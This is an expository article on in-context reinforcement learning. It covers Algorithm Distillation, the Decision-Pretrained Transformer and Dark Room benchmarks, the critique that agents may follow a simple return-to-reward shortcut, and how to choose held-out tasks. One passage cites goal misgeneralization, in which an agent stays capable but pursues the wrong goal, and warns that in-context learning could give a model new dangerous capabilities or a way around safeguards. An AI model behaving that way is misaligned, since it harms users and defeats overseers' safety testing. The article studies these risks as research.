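# Measuring whether in-context learners adapt to new tasks or memorise training tasks

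## What does it mean for an agent to learn a new task from its context?

In-context learning is a change in a neural network's behaviour that comes from its input, while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. The idea is familiar from large language models, which often handle a new case the same way as a few worked examples in their prompt. Researchers have looked for the same ability in agents, programs that act in an environment step by step and collect rewards. They train one agent on many tasks, freeze its weights and give it a task that it did not meet in training. In many experiments, the agent's score rises as its record of the new task grows.

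*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this rise in-context improvement. It uses the name in-context reinforcement learning for the hypothesis that the improvement happens because the network runs some reinforcement-learning algorithm in its forward pass, the single computation that turns an input into an output. Improvement is easy to see on a curve, but its cause is harder to establish, because a frozen agent can score well on an unseen task for several reasons, some of which involve no learning.

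### A room with a hidden goal

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang et al., 2022) uses a test world called Dark Room, which is simple enough to introduce the basic terms. The room is a 9 × 9 grid of cells. The agent starts in the centre, and at each step it moves one cell or stays where it is. It observes only its own position. One unmarked cell is the goal, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it reaches that cell. After 20 steps, the agent returns to the centre and starts again.

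Each run of 20 steps is an episode, and the sum of rewards in an episode is the return (many papers also discount later rewards). The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A task is one environment with one reward function, so each of the room's 81 possible goal positions defines a different task.

Suppose the agent stumbles on the goal in its third episode, three cells right of the centre and two up. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm stores the discovery in the weights: it adjusts them a little so that the rewarded actions become more probable, and it usually needs a great many such adjustments. An agent with frozen weights cannot do this. It can, however, receive the record of the third episode as part of its input in the fourth, and if it now walks straight to the goal, the record caused the change. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context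 Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write the contrast as

$$\underbrace{\pi_{\theta'}(a \mid o),\quad \theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta;\tau)}_{\text{learning in the weights}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\pi_\theta(a \mid o, C),\quad \theta \text{ unchanged}}_{\text{learning from context}}$$

Here π is the policy, θ the weights, *a* the action and *o* the current observation. On the left, τ is the recorded experience, 𝓛 a loss computed from it and α the size of the adjustment. On the right, *C* is the context, which consists of the past observations, actions and rewards, or the demonstrations, that the agent receives along with *o*.

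There are several ways to train a network to use *C*. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network to maximise its reward over a series of episodes in one task, with an internal state that carries over between episodes. Another approach puts an expert's demonstration of the test task in the context beforehand. Laskin and colleagues point out that the generalist agent Gato needs such a demonstration to adapt. Most recent work builds on two other methods. Both use supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce given answers.

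### Algorithm Distillation

Laskin and colleagues began by training a separate agent from scratch on each training task, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They saved each agent's full learning history, from the first aimless episodes to the last competent ones. For their grid worlds, they collected 2,000 of these histories.

They then trained a single transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next action in the histories from what came before it. The loss is

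$$\text{loss}(\theta) \;=\; \sum_{n}\,\sum_{t}\; -\log P_\theta\!\left(a_{n,t} \,\middle|\, h_{n,t-1},\; o_{n,t}\right)$$

where *n* counts the histories, *t* counts the steps, *h* is the history up to the previous step, *o* the current observation and *a* the action that the original agent took. The loss is small when the network gives that action a high probability. Rewards enter only as part of the history, and nothing in the formula asks the network to collect any.

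This should produce a learner because the original agent's actions depend on how much it has learned so far. To predict them well, the network has to infer from the history how good the agent currently is and how its next move will improve on its earlier ones. The context must span more than one episode, since a shorter stretch shows no progress. Laskin and colleagues found that near-optimal learning needed contexts of two to four episodes. They also trained the same network on expert behaviour alone, where there is no progress to imitate, and in most settings it failed to explore or learn. When they instead kept only every tenth episode of each history, which makes the recorded progress faster, the resulting agent needed less experience than the algorithm it had imitated.

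At test time the weights are frozen and the context starts empty, which is called a cold start. As the agent acts, its observations, actions and rewards fill the context, and the oldest entries drop out when the context is full. Algorithm Distillation agents improved from a cold start in Dark Room, but the training loss does not guarantee that they do so by running the source algorithm. Anything that predicts the recorded actions well lowers the loss, including a shortcut that works only for the kind of task in the recordings.

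### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the learning histories and gave the network the right answer directly. One training example comes about as follows:

1. Draw a task from the training distribution.
2. Collect a dataset *D* of transitions in that task. Each transition records a state, an action, the next state and the reward, and random behaviour is good enough to produce them.
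3. Draw a separate query state *s*.
4. Label it with *a*\*, the optimal action in that state for that task. The experimenter can supply this because the experimenter knows where the goal is.

The network *M* learns to predict the label from the query state and the transitions, by minimising the expected value of

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log M_\theta\!\left(a^{*} \mid s,\, D_j\right)$$

where *D<sub>j</sub>* contains the first *j* transitions. It therefore gets practice with almost no evidence and with plenty. In a cold-start test *D* is empty. The agent samples its actions from the network's output for one episode, adds the episode to *D*, and repeats. When no optimal policy is available for the labels, Lee and colleagues found that the actions of another trained agent could replace it at a slight cost in performance. *Vintix II* (2026) has since applied the recipe to a generalist agent.

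It is not obvious that such a network would explore, since every label in its training shows somebody who already knows the way. The explanation is Bayesian. A network that minimises this loss perfectly outputs the probability of each action being the optimal one, given the evidence:

$$M_\theta(a \mid s, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\; \pi^{*}_{\tau}(a \mid s)$$

In this formula, τ is a task, π\*<sub>τ</sub> is the optimal policy for it, and *P*(τ | *D*) is the posterior, the probability that τ is the current task given the transitions in *D*. With an empty dataset in Dark Room, every goal is equally likely, so the output at the centre spreads over the directions in which goals might lie. Visiting a cell without receiving a reward removes that goal from the sum. After a single reward, only one goal remains possible, and the agent heads for it. Sampling from such an output resembles posterior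 sampling, an established method that draws one task at random from the posterior, acts for an episode as if that task were the true one, and then updates the posterior. The agent explores because the draw is random.

Lee and colleagues prove that the two procedures produce the same distribution of behaviour if the network fits its training distribution exactly and whoever collected the transitions chose actions without privileged knowledge of the task. The proof also requires training the network with the states and actions of the current episode so far as additional input. Without these, the network in effect draws a new task at every step, so it may head towards one goal and then turn towards another. The change makes no difference in bandits, where each episode has a single choice. In longer tasks, the practical version only approximates posterior sampling.

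A more important limit is that the sum includes only tasks in the training distribution. Lee and colleagues' bound on the agent's losses grows with the ratio of a task's probability in testing to its probability in training. If a task had zero probability in training, the ratio is unbounded and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem therefore covers an agent that works out which task from the training distribution it faces. Lee and colleagues also report good experimental results on goals and reward distributions that were absent from training, but the theorem does not explain them.

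Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, fit Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer into one framework. In both, the network learns to imitate what an expert would do on average, given the history so far. In Algorithm Distillation, the expert is the source algorithm, which works from the same history as the network. In the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, the expert has access to the true environment, and its actions are averaged over all the environments that are still possible given the history. A distilled agent is therefore trained to do somewhat better than the behaviour in its context, whereas a decision-pretrained agent is trained to choose the best action straight away.

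### Four explanations of a good score

Suppose that an agent from either recipe does well on a task outside its training set.

An agent may succeed at a new task by recalling a behaviour it learned in training. If the new task resembles a training task, the observation can be enough to trigger the behaviour stored in the weights for that task, and that behaviour may happen to earn reward here too. In *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) describe this problem for a network that has to judge how far an object in a picture has turned from its standard position. For each object, the network gets a few examples that reveal the standard position. If there are few objects in training, it can memorise all their standard positions, recognise the object from the picture and ignore the examples. It then does very well on the objects it knows but has no way to judge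 a new one. Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as zero mutual information between the prediction and the task's data, given the query and the weights, which means that swapping the examples would not change the prediction.

The same definition fits a fixed policy, which also ignores earlier episodes but behaves the same way in every task. Yin and colleagues also describe a system that recommends medicines from a patient's symptoms and medical history. If it learns to ignore the history, it can still reach a baseline accuracy on new patients, because symptoms alone provide a good deal of information about the right prescription. In control problems, researchers sometimes want a fixed policy. *NoRML* (2019) contrasts learning to adapt with earlier methods that train a single policy robust to many different dynamics. Even in Dark Room, a fixed route that enters a new cell at each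 of its 20 steps will cross a quarter of the 80 possible goals outside the centre. A score above that of random movement is therefore weak evidence of adaptation.

In task recognition, a model uses the context only to identify which of its trained tasks is present. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and tested language models on 16 classification datasets. In one condition, the examples in the prompt had random labels, so they still showed what kind of task it was (judging the sentiment of film reviews, for example) but not which answer went with which input. With eight such examples, even models with 350 million parameters beat chance by roughly 5 to 10 points. Larger models and longer prompts hardly raised the score.

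Their test cannot be applied to agents unchanged. A language model can recognise sentiment classification without correct pairs of input and label, but an agent in Dark Room needs to know which position went with which reward to tell even a familiar goal from the others. Scrambling the rewards in the context would therefore hurt an agent that only recognises familiar tasks as much as one that learns new ones.

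Training also rewards recognition. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) treats the identity of the task as a hidden part of the environment's state. On that view, an optimal agent needs only the current state and the posterior over tasks. An agent that recognises training tasks perfectly can get the best possible score on the training distribution, so learning to do more would not raise its training score. Moeini and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that early in-context agents generalised poorly because they relied on recognition, looking for the training tasks most like the test task and acting as if they were in one of those.

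In task learning, the agent uses the context to work out behaviour that no training task required. Pan and colleagues tested language models for a similar ability by replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned for every prompt. The small models gained little from extra examples. The largest ones improved steadily, and with 16 examples two of them did as well as they had with the ordinary labels. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, later found that task recognition and task learning compete during training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context performance.

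The border between recognition and learning is blurry. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they measured as learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps new patterns back to concepts it already has. One can describe almost any learner as a recogniser with enough hypotheses. The practical way to distinguish the two is to test whether the agent's behaviour comes to include something that its training tasks never required. The table gives the predictions for the pure cases, though a real agent may well combine them.

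| Explanation | Trained tasks | Parametric variations | New behaviours | Empty context | Misleading context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | High score from the first episode | Score falls as the setting moves away from its trained value; experience does not help | Fails and repeats an old behaviour | No effect | No effect |
| Fixed policy | Same score in every episode | Score holds within the range the policy tolerates; experience does not help | Succeeds only where the old behaviour happens to pay | No effect | No effect |
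| Task recognition | Score climbs to the trained level once the context identifies the task | Score climbs, then stops at what the best-matching trained behaviour can earn | Settles on the nearest trained behaviour and stays low | Weak start, then a rise | Acts for the wrong trained task until new evidence outweighs the old |
| Task learning | Score climbs with experience | Score climbs towards the best possible in the new setting | Score climbs with experience | Weak start, then a rise | Weak start, then correction from the agent's own experience |

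Tests with empty and misleading contexts show whether an agent uses its context, but do little to show whether it is learning a new task or recognising one from training. This distinction matters for an argument in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the frozen weights must carry out some reinforcement-learning process, because nothing else plausibly explains why performance on new tasks rises as the context grows. Rising performance is strong evidence against recall and a fixed policy. But the performance of an agent that only recognises tasks also rises with more context. Under a broad definition of reinforcement learning, recognition even counts as such a process, though the agent is still limited to what it was trained to do.

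Tasks that require new behaviours separate learning from recognition most clearly, although success on them is more informative than failure. Success is hard to explain by recognition, but an agent that does learn might still fail because the task was too difficult or the context too short. Parametric variations are weaker evidence in both directions, because a trained behaviour may be close to the best one when a parameter such as gravity has changed by only a few per cent.

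### What follows outside the training tasks

How far a test result generalises depends on how the agent achieved its score. If it used recall or a fixed policy, the result holds only for tasks on which the old behaviour still works, and more experience will not widen that range. If it recognised the task, the result extends to whatever the training distribution covered. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) observe in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* that policies trained to adapt are often effective only on the exact distribution of tasks they were trained on, as one would expect if they were recognising tasks. Only task learning supports the claim that an agent will cope with tasks its designers did not foresee.

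The explanations also point to different kinds of failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes an agent that becomes incompetent outside its training distribution from one that stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example of the second kind, an agent that still avoids obstacles skilfully but navigates to the wrong place. It argues that this kind may be more dangerous, since a capable agent can reach arbitrarily bad states. A recogniser seems especially prone to this failure in an unfamiliar task, because it matches the situation to the nearest task it knows and carries out that task well.

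If an agent really learns from context, a list of its training tasks no longer bounds what it can do. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that without an understanding of how in-context learning works, it is hard to predict how a prompt will change a language model's behaviour in deployment, and that the change might include new dangerous capabilities or a way around safeguards. A safety test of every trained behaviour would cover most of what an agent can do if it only recognises tasks from training, but it would miss whatever a learner could pick up from its next context.

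## Can a simple rule learned in training pass for a learning algorithm?

Laskin and colleagues concluded from their 2022 experiments that a frozen transformer can do reinforcement learning in context. Critics soon objected that their agents could be following a much simpler rule of returning to wherever the last reward came from. The objection also affects later work, because researchers still use Dark Room and its variants as standard tests of in-context agents. If the rule is enough to pass these tests, passing them is weak evidence that an agent could learn anything else.

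### The 2022 experiments

Laskin and colleagues chose environments in which the first observation does not reveal the task. The agent has to explore, so a policy that ignores earlier episodes should do badly. For comparison, they trained RL², the older recurrent method, for a billion steps and treated its final score as a rough upper bound.

| Environment | Setting | Reward | Possible tasks | Algorithm Distillation's final score |
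|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 9 × 9 grid | 1 each time the agent is at the goal | 81 | Matches RL² |
| Dark Room (Hard) | 17 × 17 grid | 1, once only, for reaching the goal | 289 | Matches RL² |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 9 × 9 grid | 1 for finding an invisible key, then 1 for an invisible door | 6,561 | Matches RL² |
| Watermaze | 3D arena, seen through first-person images | 1 for finding a hidden platform | Infinitely many | Within 13% of RL² |

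Key-to-Door has 81 × 81 tasks because the key and the door can each be in any cell. The training data covered fewer than 2,000 of them, yet the agent became nearly optimal on mostly new test tasks. When the same network was trained only on expert behaviour, its performance stayed flat or got worse in the two Dark Room environments and Watermaze, and improved slightly in Key-to-Door.

A fifth experiment used a bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several arms, each with its own payoff. Here it made 100 picks among ten arms. Rewards were under the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and under the even-numbered arms 95% of the time in testing. The source algorithm was UCB, a classical method that picks the arm with the highest optimistic payoff estimate. Algorithm Distillation and RL² both did well on bandits like those in training. After the switch to even arms,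 Algorithm Distillation still scored nearly as well as UCB, while RL² and the expert-trained model did not.

### The objection

Critics object that these tasks are nearly identical. Every Dark Room task is to reach one cell in the same empty grid, and that cell stays fixed for the whole test. Once the context contains a reward, it also contains the position where the agent received it. An agent therefore only needs to return to that position if the context contains a reward, and wander otherwise. On this view, even the wandering may be imitation rather than a strategy for gathering information, since the training histories all begin with unskilled agents that move more or less at random.

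The objection also applies to the larger task sets. In Key-to-Door, the agent has to remember two positions instead of one. With about 2,000 training tasks spread over 81 cells, each cell held the key about 25 times and the door about 25 times, so most test tasks were new pairs of familiar positions. Watermaze is harder because the agent has to recognise places from the wall colours and steer in first person, but once it can do that, the same rule solves the task.

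The results for context length also fit the rule. Laskin and colleagues saw the first signs of improvement when the context was about as long as one episode, just enough to carry a rewarded position into the next. Even at the end of a 1,000-episode test, an agent could use only the last few episodes.

### What the rule earns in Dark Room

Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, used a version of Dark Room in which the rule's score is easy to calculate. They trained on 65 of the 81 goals and tested on the other 16. As usual, episodes lasted 20 steps and started at the centre, with a reward of 1 for every step on the goal.

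The centre is between 0 and 4 cells from the goal in each direction, so the average distance over all 81 goals is

$$\bar d \;=\; 2\times\frac{2\,(1+2+3+4)}{9} \;=\; \frac{40}{9} \;\approx\; 4.4 \text{ moves.}$$

An agent that knows the goal arrives on step *d* and stays there, which earns it 21 − *d* rewards, counting the one on arrival. If the goal is the central cell, it earns 20. The average is therefore

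$$\frac{80\times 21 + 20}{81} \;-\; \frac{40}{9} \;\approx\; 16.5 .$$

No agent can beat this average, even if the experimenter tells it the goal. Once an agent that follows the rule finds the goal, it earns the same average in every later episode.

Finding the goal can also be quick. The 80 cells around the centre divide into four blocks of 4 × 5 cells, arranged like the vanes of a pinwheel, and each block has a corner cell next to the centre. An agent can step into that corner and snake through all 20 cells before the episode ends, so it can search the whole room in four episodes. Zisman and colleagues tested for 250 episodes, so this search would reduce the agent's total by at most 1.6%. Random wandering would take longer but lead to the same plateau.

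The 16 held-out goals therefore cannot distinguish the rule from a general learning algorithm, since both reach the ceiling. They do rule out the cruder explanation that the agent memorised 65 separate destinations, because such an agent would never settle on a sixty-sixth. Success on new goals shows that the network can treat any position in the grid as a possible goal, which is all the rule requires.

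Real agents have not needed more than the rule to get their scores. One of Zisman and colleagues' agents earned 14.08 on the unseen goals, about 85% of the ceiling, although its training data contained no learning algorithm. To make the data, Zisman and colleagues took a policy already able to reach the goal, made it act at random, and gradually reduced the share of random moves. For this agent they never reduced it to zero, and the best policy in the data earned only 6.36. If an agent can do this well after training on data from a policy that never learned, a good score in Dark Room is not evidence that the network has absorbed a learning algorithm from its data.

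The method performs worse on more complicated tasks. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested it in a Dark Room with safety costs and found that it failed to generalise outside its training distribution. The paper attributes this to the artificial histories, which do not reflect how a real learner progresses.

Some agents perform worse than the simple rule would. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) tested several methods on 20 held-out goals, with 40 attempts at each task. Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer made little progress, especially in larger rooms. The paper's own agent, which retrieves past experience from an external memory, was nearly optimal in a 10 × 10 room. It imitated successful episodes and avoided routes that had earned little reward, which is close to what the critics describe.

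### What the rule explains, and where it falls short

The expert-only model seems at first to be a problem for the critics, because it had the same architecture and the same long context but did not learn to return to the reward. They answer that experts always reach the goal, so the model never saw a failed episode and had no chance to learn what to do after one. They guess that it picks a destination from its training data and keeps going there. Laskin and colleagues similarly explain that the test requires exploration, which expert data do not contain. The slight improvement in Key-to-Door fits both accounts, because there the agent starts each episode in a random cell, which is sometimes near the key.

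In another experiment, Laskin and colleagues filled the context in advance with stretches of the source algorithm's history, ranging from nearly random to nearly expert behaviour. The expert-only model roughly maintained the level of performance it was given, so it could evidently make some use of a good demonstration but could not recover from a bad one. The comparison shows that training data need to include failures, but not that the network learned a general algorithm from them.

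Algorithm Distillation, by contrast, improved on every starting point until it was nearly optimal, and it got there faster from better ones. The simple rule alone does not predict this, because an agent that walks straight to the last reward should perform at its best as soon as its context contains one, however clumsy the surrounding behaviour. The critics allow that the agent may also roughly match the incompetence of the behaviour in its context. That is plausible, but it makes the two explanations more similar, since a network that judges the skill in its context and then does slightly better is doing much of what Algorithm Distillation is supposed to teach.

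The agent's speed doesn't show whether it learned a simple rule or a learning algorithm. It learned from less experience than its source algorithm, which is surprising because it was trained to imitate that algorithm. One suggestion was that the agent learned to copy the last good episode instead, because that is easier than imitating the algorithm faithfully. Laskin and colleagues instead attribute the speed to how the training data was recorded. In the grid worlds, the source algorithm ran 100 copies of its agent in parallel and pooled what they learned, but each copy's history was recorded separately. Each recording therefore shows progress that took the experience of all 100 copies.

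The bandit task is the paper's best evidence against the simple rule. If rewards are random, a single reward is weak evidence that an arm is good, because even an arm that gives a reward only four times in ten will sometimes produce one. An agent that always returned to the last rewarded arm would often waste picks on a poor one. To come close to UCB's performance, an agent has to compare the arms' records and keep trying those it knows little about.

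Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, repeated the test with a redesigned version of Algorithm Distillation. Of their 10,000 training bandits, 95% favoured the odd arms and 5% favoured the even ones, so training included about 500 bandits of the test kind. The agent came close to Thompson sampling, the bandit form of posterior sampling, both when the even arms were better and when neither group was. Evidence in the context can therefore overcome a strong expectation from training. The bare rule does not explain this, but task recognition does, because a recogniser that starts with odds of 19 to 1 against the even arms will still come to favour them after enough rewards.

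*Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which the model first uses its history to recognise which task it faces and then acts as the source algorithm would in that task.

Others who discussed the objection disagreed about how much it mattered. Some accepted that the tasks were narrow but saw them as a first step, and thought the agents might have learned both a shortcut and some of the source algorithm. Others argued that sequence models are known to imitate many kinds of agents, so a passable imitation of a crude learner would not be very surprising. Another doubt concerned the whole approach. In these small worlds, one successful episode gives the agent all the information it needs. In a large world with random events, it would have to estimate probabilities from many episodes, and the early ones would drop out of its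 context before it had enough.

### Changing what the actions do

In a better test, remembering the goal's position is not enough to reach it. Lee and colleagues built such a test, Dark Room (Permuted), by shuffling the actions. The goal is always in the same corner, but the action that moves the agent left in one task may move it up in another. Five actions can be arranged in 120 ways, and they held out 20 of these arrangements.

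The Decision-Pretrained Transformer found the optimal policy for every held-out arrangement from 100 steps of recorded experience. Its total reward was 83, the maximum possible if the agent has to cross a 10 × 10 room from corner to corner (18 moves) in a 100-step episode. When it started with an empty context, it became nearly optimal within one episode of identifying the arrangement.

Going back to the reward isn't enough to produce this result, because the agent also has to know which action takes it there. It must have learned the effects of the actions from its context. This is easy to learn, though, because the room is deterministic, so trying an action once away from the walls shows what it does. The agent had also seen each pairing of an action with its effect in training. A pairing such as "the first action moves left" occurs in 24 of the 120 arrangements, and Lee and colleagues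 held out only 20, so at least four arrangements with that pairing remained for training. The agent had to combine familiar pairings in a new way, much as in Key-to-Door.

The test has since become a common benchmark. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2025) and *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both use a 9 × 9 version and hold out a tenth of the arrangements. Both also fix the start and the goal in opposite corners. This allows another shortcut, because an agent that has reached the goal once can repeat the same actions in order without knowing what any of them does. Its route would probably be longer than necessary, so an optimal score is better evidence than merely reaching the goal. Starting each episode in a random cell would remove the shortcut.

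Sinii and colleagues tested ordinary Algorithm Distillation on a harder version of Dark Room, in which each action is a sequence of three elementary moves. This gives 125 actions, and they used 50 for training and kept 75 for testing. The agent handled new goals well as long as the actions stayed the same, but its success rate fell when they shuffled the 50 familiar actions or replaced them with 50 new ones. Training it on shuffled actions did not help.

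This is the clearest result in the critics' favour. The source algorithm was Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience and works the same however the actions are numbered. If the network had learned to run Q-learning in its context, shuffling the actions should have made no difference. The agent had instead learned something that works for any goal, but only if its actions keep the same meanings, so its success on held-out goals did not reveal the problem.

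Sinii and colleagues traced the failure to the network's final layer, which ties each output to one action. Their redesigned model, Headless-AD, drops this layer and represents each action by a random vector, which is redrawn at each training step. Its input starts with a list of the available actions, and it has to infer from the context what each one does. After training on the same 50 actions, it handled shuffled actions, new actions and the full set of 125, with an average success rate of 87%. After training on bandits with at most 20 arms, it did as well as Thompson sampling on bandits with 50.

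Headless-AD thus uses its context to learn what actions it has never seen do, which goes beyond returning to a reward. Its training also required this at every step, because fresh vectors made even familiar actions look new. Judging by the two sets of results, agents probably learn to infer from context what their training forces them to infer. Lee and colleagues' agent had trained on about 100 arrangements of five actions and could handle the remaining arrangements. Ordinary Algorithm Distillation was trained without having to infer what its actions did, and extra training with 50 shuffled actions was not enough to teach it to do so.

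### Looking inside the network

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From memories to maps*, studied how such an agent reaches its decisions. They trained small transformers on 5 × 5 grids using the Decision-Pretrained Transformer's training method. The agent saw a random pattern for each cell instead of its coordinates, and the patterns changed with every task, so it had to work out the grid's layout from its context. It came close to its best performance after a single reward. It took shortcuts in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for chance behaviour, and often went through cells absent from its context.

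To find out how the network did this, they tested which quantities a linear readout could recover from its activity. By the second of its three layers, the readout could recover both the position of the current cell and the direction of the goal. They then blocked the network's access to its memories of the cells between the agent and the goal, and it still chose correctly. An agent that planned its route step by step would have needed those memories. They also did not find the value estimates that standard algorithms build up gradually. The network seems to compute the angle to the goal and move in that direction.

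This is a version of the critics' rule, in that the agent heads straight for the remembered reward, but it first builds a map from its context, which the rule does not include. Training in mazes shaped like branching trees, where a straight line to the goal is useless, produced a different method. Only 6 of the 127 places in the test maze require a choice between the left and right branch, and everywhere else the best move is back towards the root. The network marks the memories that lie on the path from root to reward, follows them when it is on that path, and otherwise moves back towards the root. Each method exploits the shape of its training environments and would be of little use in the other kind.

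### Moving the goal or changing the kind of task

Moving the goal during the test would also expose the rule. Suppose the context holds four episodes and the goal moves after the agent has found it. An agent that relies on any reward in its context would keep walking to the old cell for up to four episodes, until the last rewarded step drops out, while an agent that also takes failures into account would start searching again soon after finding the cell empty. Run and Ding point out that a model trained on unchanging tasks may learn to keep relying on behaviour that used to earn a high return. They recommend that training histories keep the moments that show when old experience has stopped being valid.

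Neither Laskin and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues moved the goal in this way. A quick recovery after the move would be good evidence that the agent wasn't just following the simple rule. A slow recovery would be harder to interpret, because ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms can also take a long time to stop repeating actions that used to be rewarded.

The critics said they would change their minds if an agent trained only on Dark Room learned a different kind of task from its context, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes. Among these experiments, a small one by Lee and colleagues comes closest. They trained an agent on expert demonstrations of two tasks in a Dark Room and tested it on a third, with only demonstrations of the first two in its context. The agent combined parts of those demonstrations into a new path that reached the third goal. This goes beyond repeating an earlier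 success, but the experiment tested only one new task, and the agent still only had to walk to a cell in a grid.

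## Which tasks should be held out, and how far from the training tasks?

The critics of Dark Room wanted to see an agent learn a different kind of task. How different the task must be depends on which explanation a researcher wants to rule out. Testing an agent on unseen goals in Dark Room, for example, rules out little more than the possibility that it memorised fixed goal locations. A precise way of describing how tasks differ would help researchers choose a better test.

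### Families of tasks

The standard mathematical description of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a rule *T* for how actions change the state, a reward function *R* and a distribution ρ of starting states. A contextual Markov decision process is a family of these, with one member for each value of an index *c*:

$$\mathcal{M}=\{M_c\}_{c\in\mathcal{C}},\qquad M_c=(S,\;A,\;T_c,\;R_c,\;\rho_c)$$

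All members share the same states and actions, but the dynamics, rewards and starting states can vary with *c*. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer et al., 2022) uses this framework to study generalisation and calls *c* the context. This is unrelated to the context in a model's input, so "task parameter" is a less confusing name.

In Dark Room, the task parameter is the goal cell, which affects only the rewards. In the version with shuffled actions, it is the arrangement of the actions, which affects only the dynamics. A task parameter can also have several parts, such as the positions of the key and the door in Key-to-Door. In experiments on in-context learning, the agent doesn't see the parameter, because it is supposed to infer it from experience.

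When tasks are defined by parameters, a split consists of two sets of parameter values, one for training and one for testing. Benjamins and colleagues point out that if researchers choose these values, they can measure how far a test task can be from the training tasks before performance starts to fall. This is harder in games that generate their levels at random, because the only known parameter may be the random seed, and levels with neighbouring seeds need not be more alike than any other two levels.

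Researchers also disagree about what counts as a new task. *AMAGO-2* (Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a platform game whose levels differ slightly in rewards, physics and layout. Most formal definitions count each level as a separate task, but few people outside the field would call an agent that plays two levels a multi-task agent. Grigsby and colleagues therefore call different games tasks and different levels variants, although they accept that the boundary is arbitrary in theory. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes new layouts with much the same reward function from new reward functions, yet gives new goal positions as an example of both. A claim of success on "unseen tasks" can therefore refer to anything from a moved goal to a new game.

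### From new draws to new domains

The table orders splits roughly by their distance from training.

| Held-out tasks | Example | Success rules out | Success leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random draws from the training distribution | Unseen goal cells in Dark Room | A separate stored answer for each training task | A rule that works for the whole family |
| Interpolation between trained values | Sine waves with amplitudes between the trained ones | A lookup table of the trained values | Using the nearest trained value, or a blend of two |
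| New combinations of seen factors | Unseen pairs of key and door positions | One stored behaviour for each complete task | Recognising each factor separately |
| Extrapolation beyond the trained range | Higher setpoints in a simulated industrial plant | Recognition alone, if the trained behaviours do badly there | A policy that tolerates the change, or a learned trend that happens to continue |
| New behaviours | Locking a door after training on other skills | Replaying a trained behaviour, if none of them earns much | Joining trained movements together, or copying a demonstration |
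| New domains | A robot with unfamiliar sensors and joints | Dependence on the trained sensors and controls | Similarities between the domains that the researchers overlooked |

A fixed policy might succeed at any of these levels, so researchers have to compare the agent with the best policy that ignores earlier episodes.

The order is only rough, because a small step outside the trained range can matter less than a wide gap inside it. A more direct measure of distance is how much an agent would lose by treating the test task as one of its training tasks:

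$$\Delta(c)\;=\;J_c(\pi^{*}_{c})\;-\;\max_{c'\in\mathcal{C}_{\text{train}}}J_c(\pi^{*}_{c'})$$

Here *J<sub>c</sub>*(π) is the expected return of policy π in task *c*, and π\*<sub>c</sub> is the best policy for that task. The first term is the best possible score. The second is the highest score an agent could get with a policy that is optimal for some training task. If the difference is small, we can't tell from a good score whether the agent learned the task or recalled a policy from training.

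A new task can be close to the training tasks by one measure of distance and far by the other. An unseen goal in Dark Room usually lies among trained goals, so it looks close. But an agent that walks to a cell next to the goal and stays there collects at most one reward on the way, while an agent that knows the goal averages about 16.5. A slight change in gravity, by contrast, may barely reduce a trained policy's performance. Dark Room also shows that a shortcut can work for the whole task family even when Δ is large.

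One experiment can hold out tasks at several distances from the training tasks. *Vintix II* holds out 46 tasks from ten domains. In its building-control domain, the agent trains on buildings in hot and cool weather and is tested in mixed weather, which is roughly interpolation. In a second energy domain, the test tasks are the last two months of a simulated year. This split extrapolates in time, though perhaps not far, because December may well resemble January, which is in the training set. The test tasks in other domains require new skills. No split tests the agent on a new domain, because the network needs a separate input and output module for each format of observations and actions. One held-out task, passing an object from hand to hand, has a format that none of the training tasks share, so the network could not attempt it and the paper counted its score as zero.

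### Meta-World's three protocols

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) designed *Meta-World* to test agents on new behaviours. Many earlier benchmarks varied only one or two numbers, such as the direction in which a simulated robot had to run. Yu and colleagues argue that we cannot expect an agent trained on such a narrow family of tasks to learn entirely new ones quickly. Meta-World has 50 skills for a simulated robot arm at a table, including pushing a puck and opening a window. Within each skill, the object and the goal can be in many different positions.

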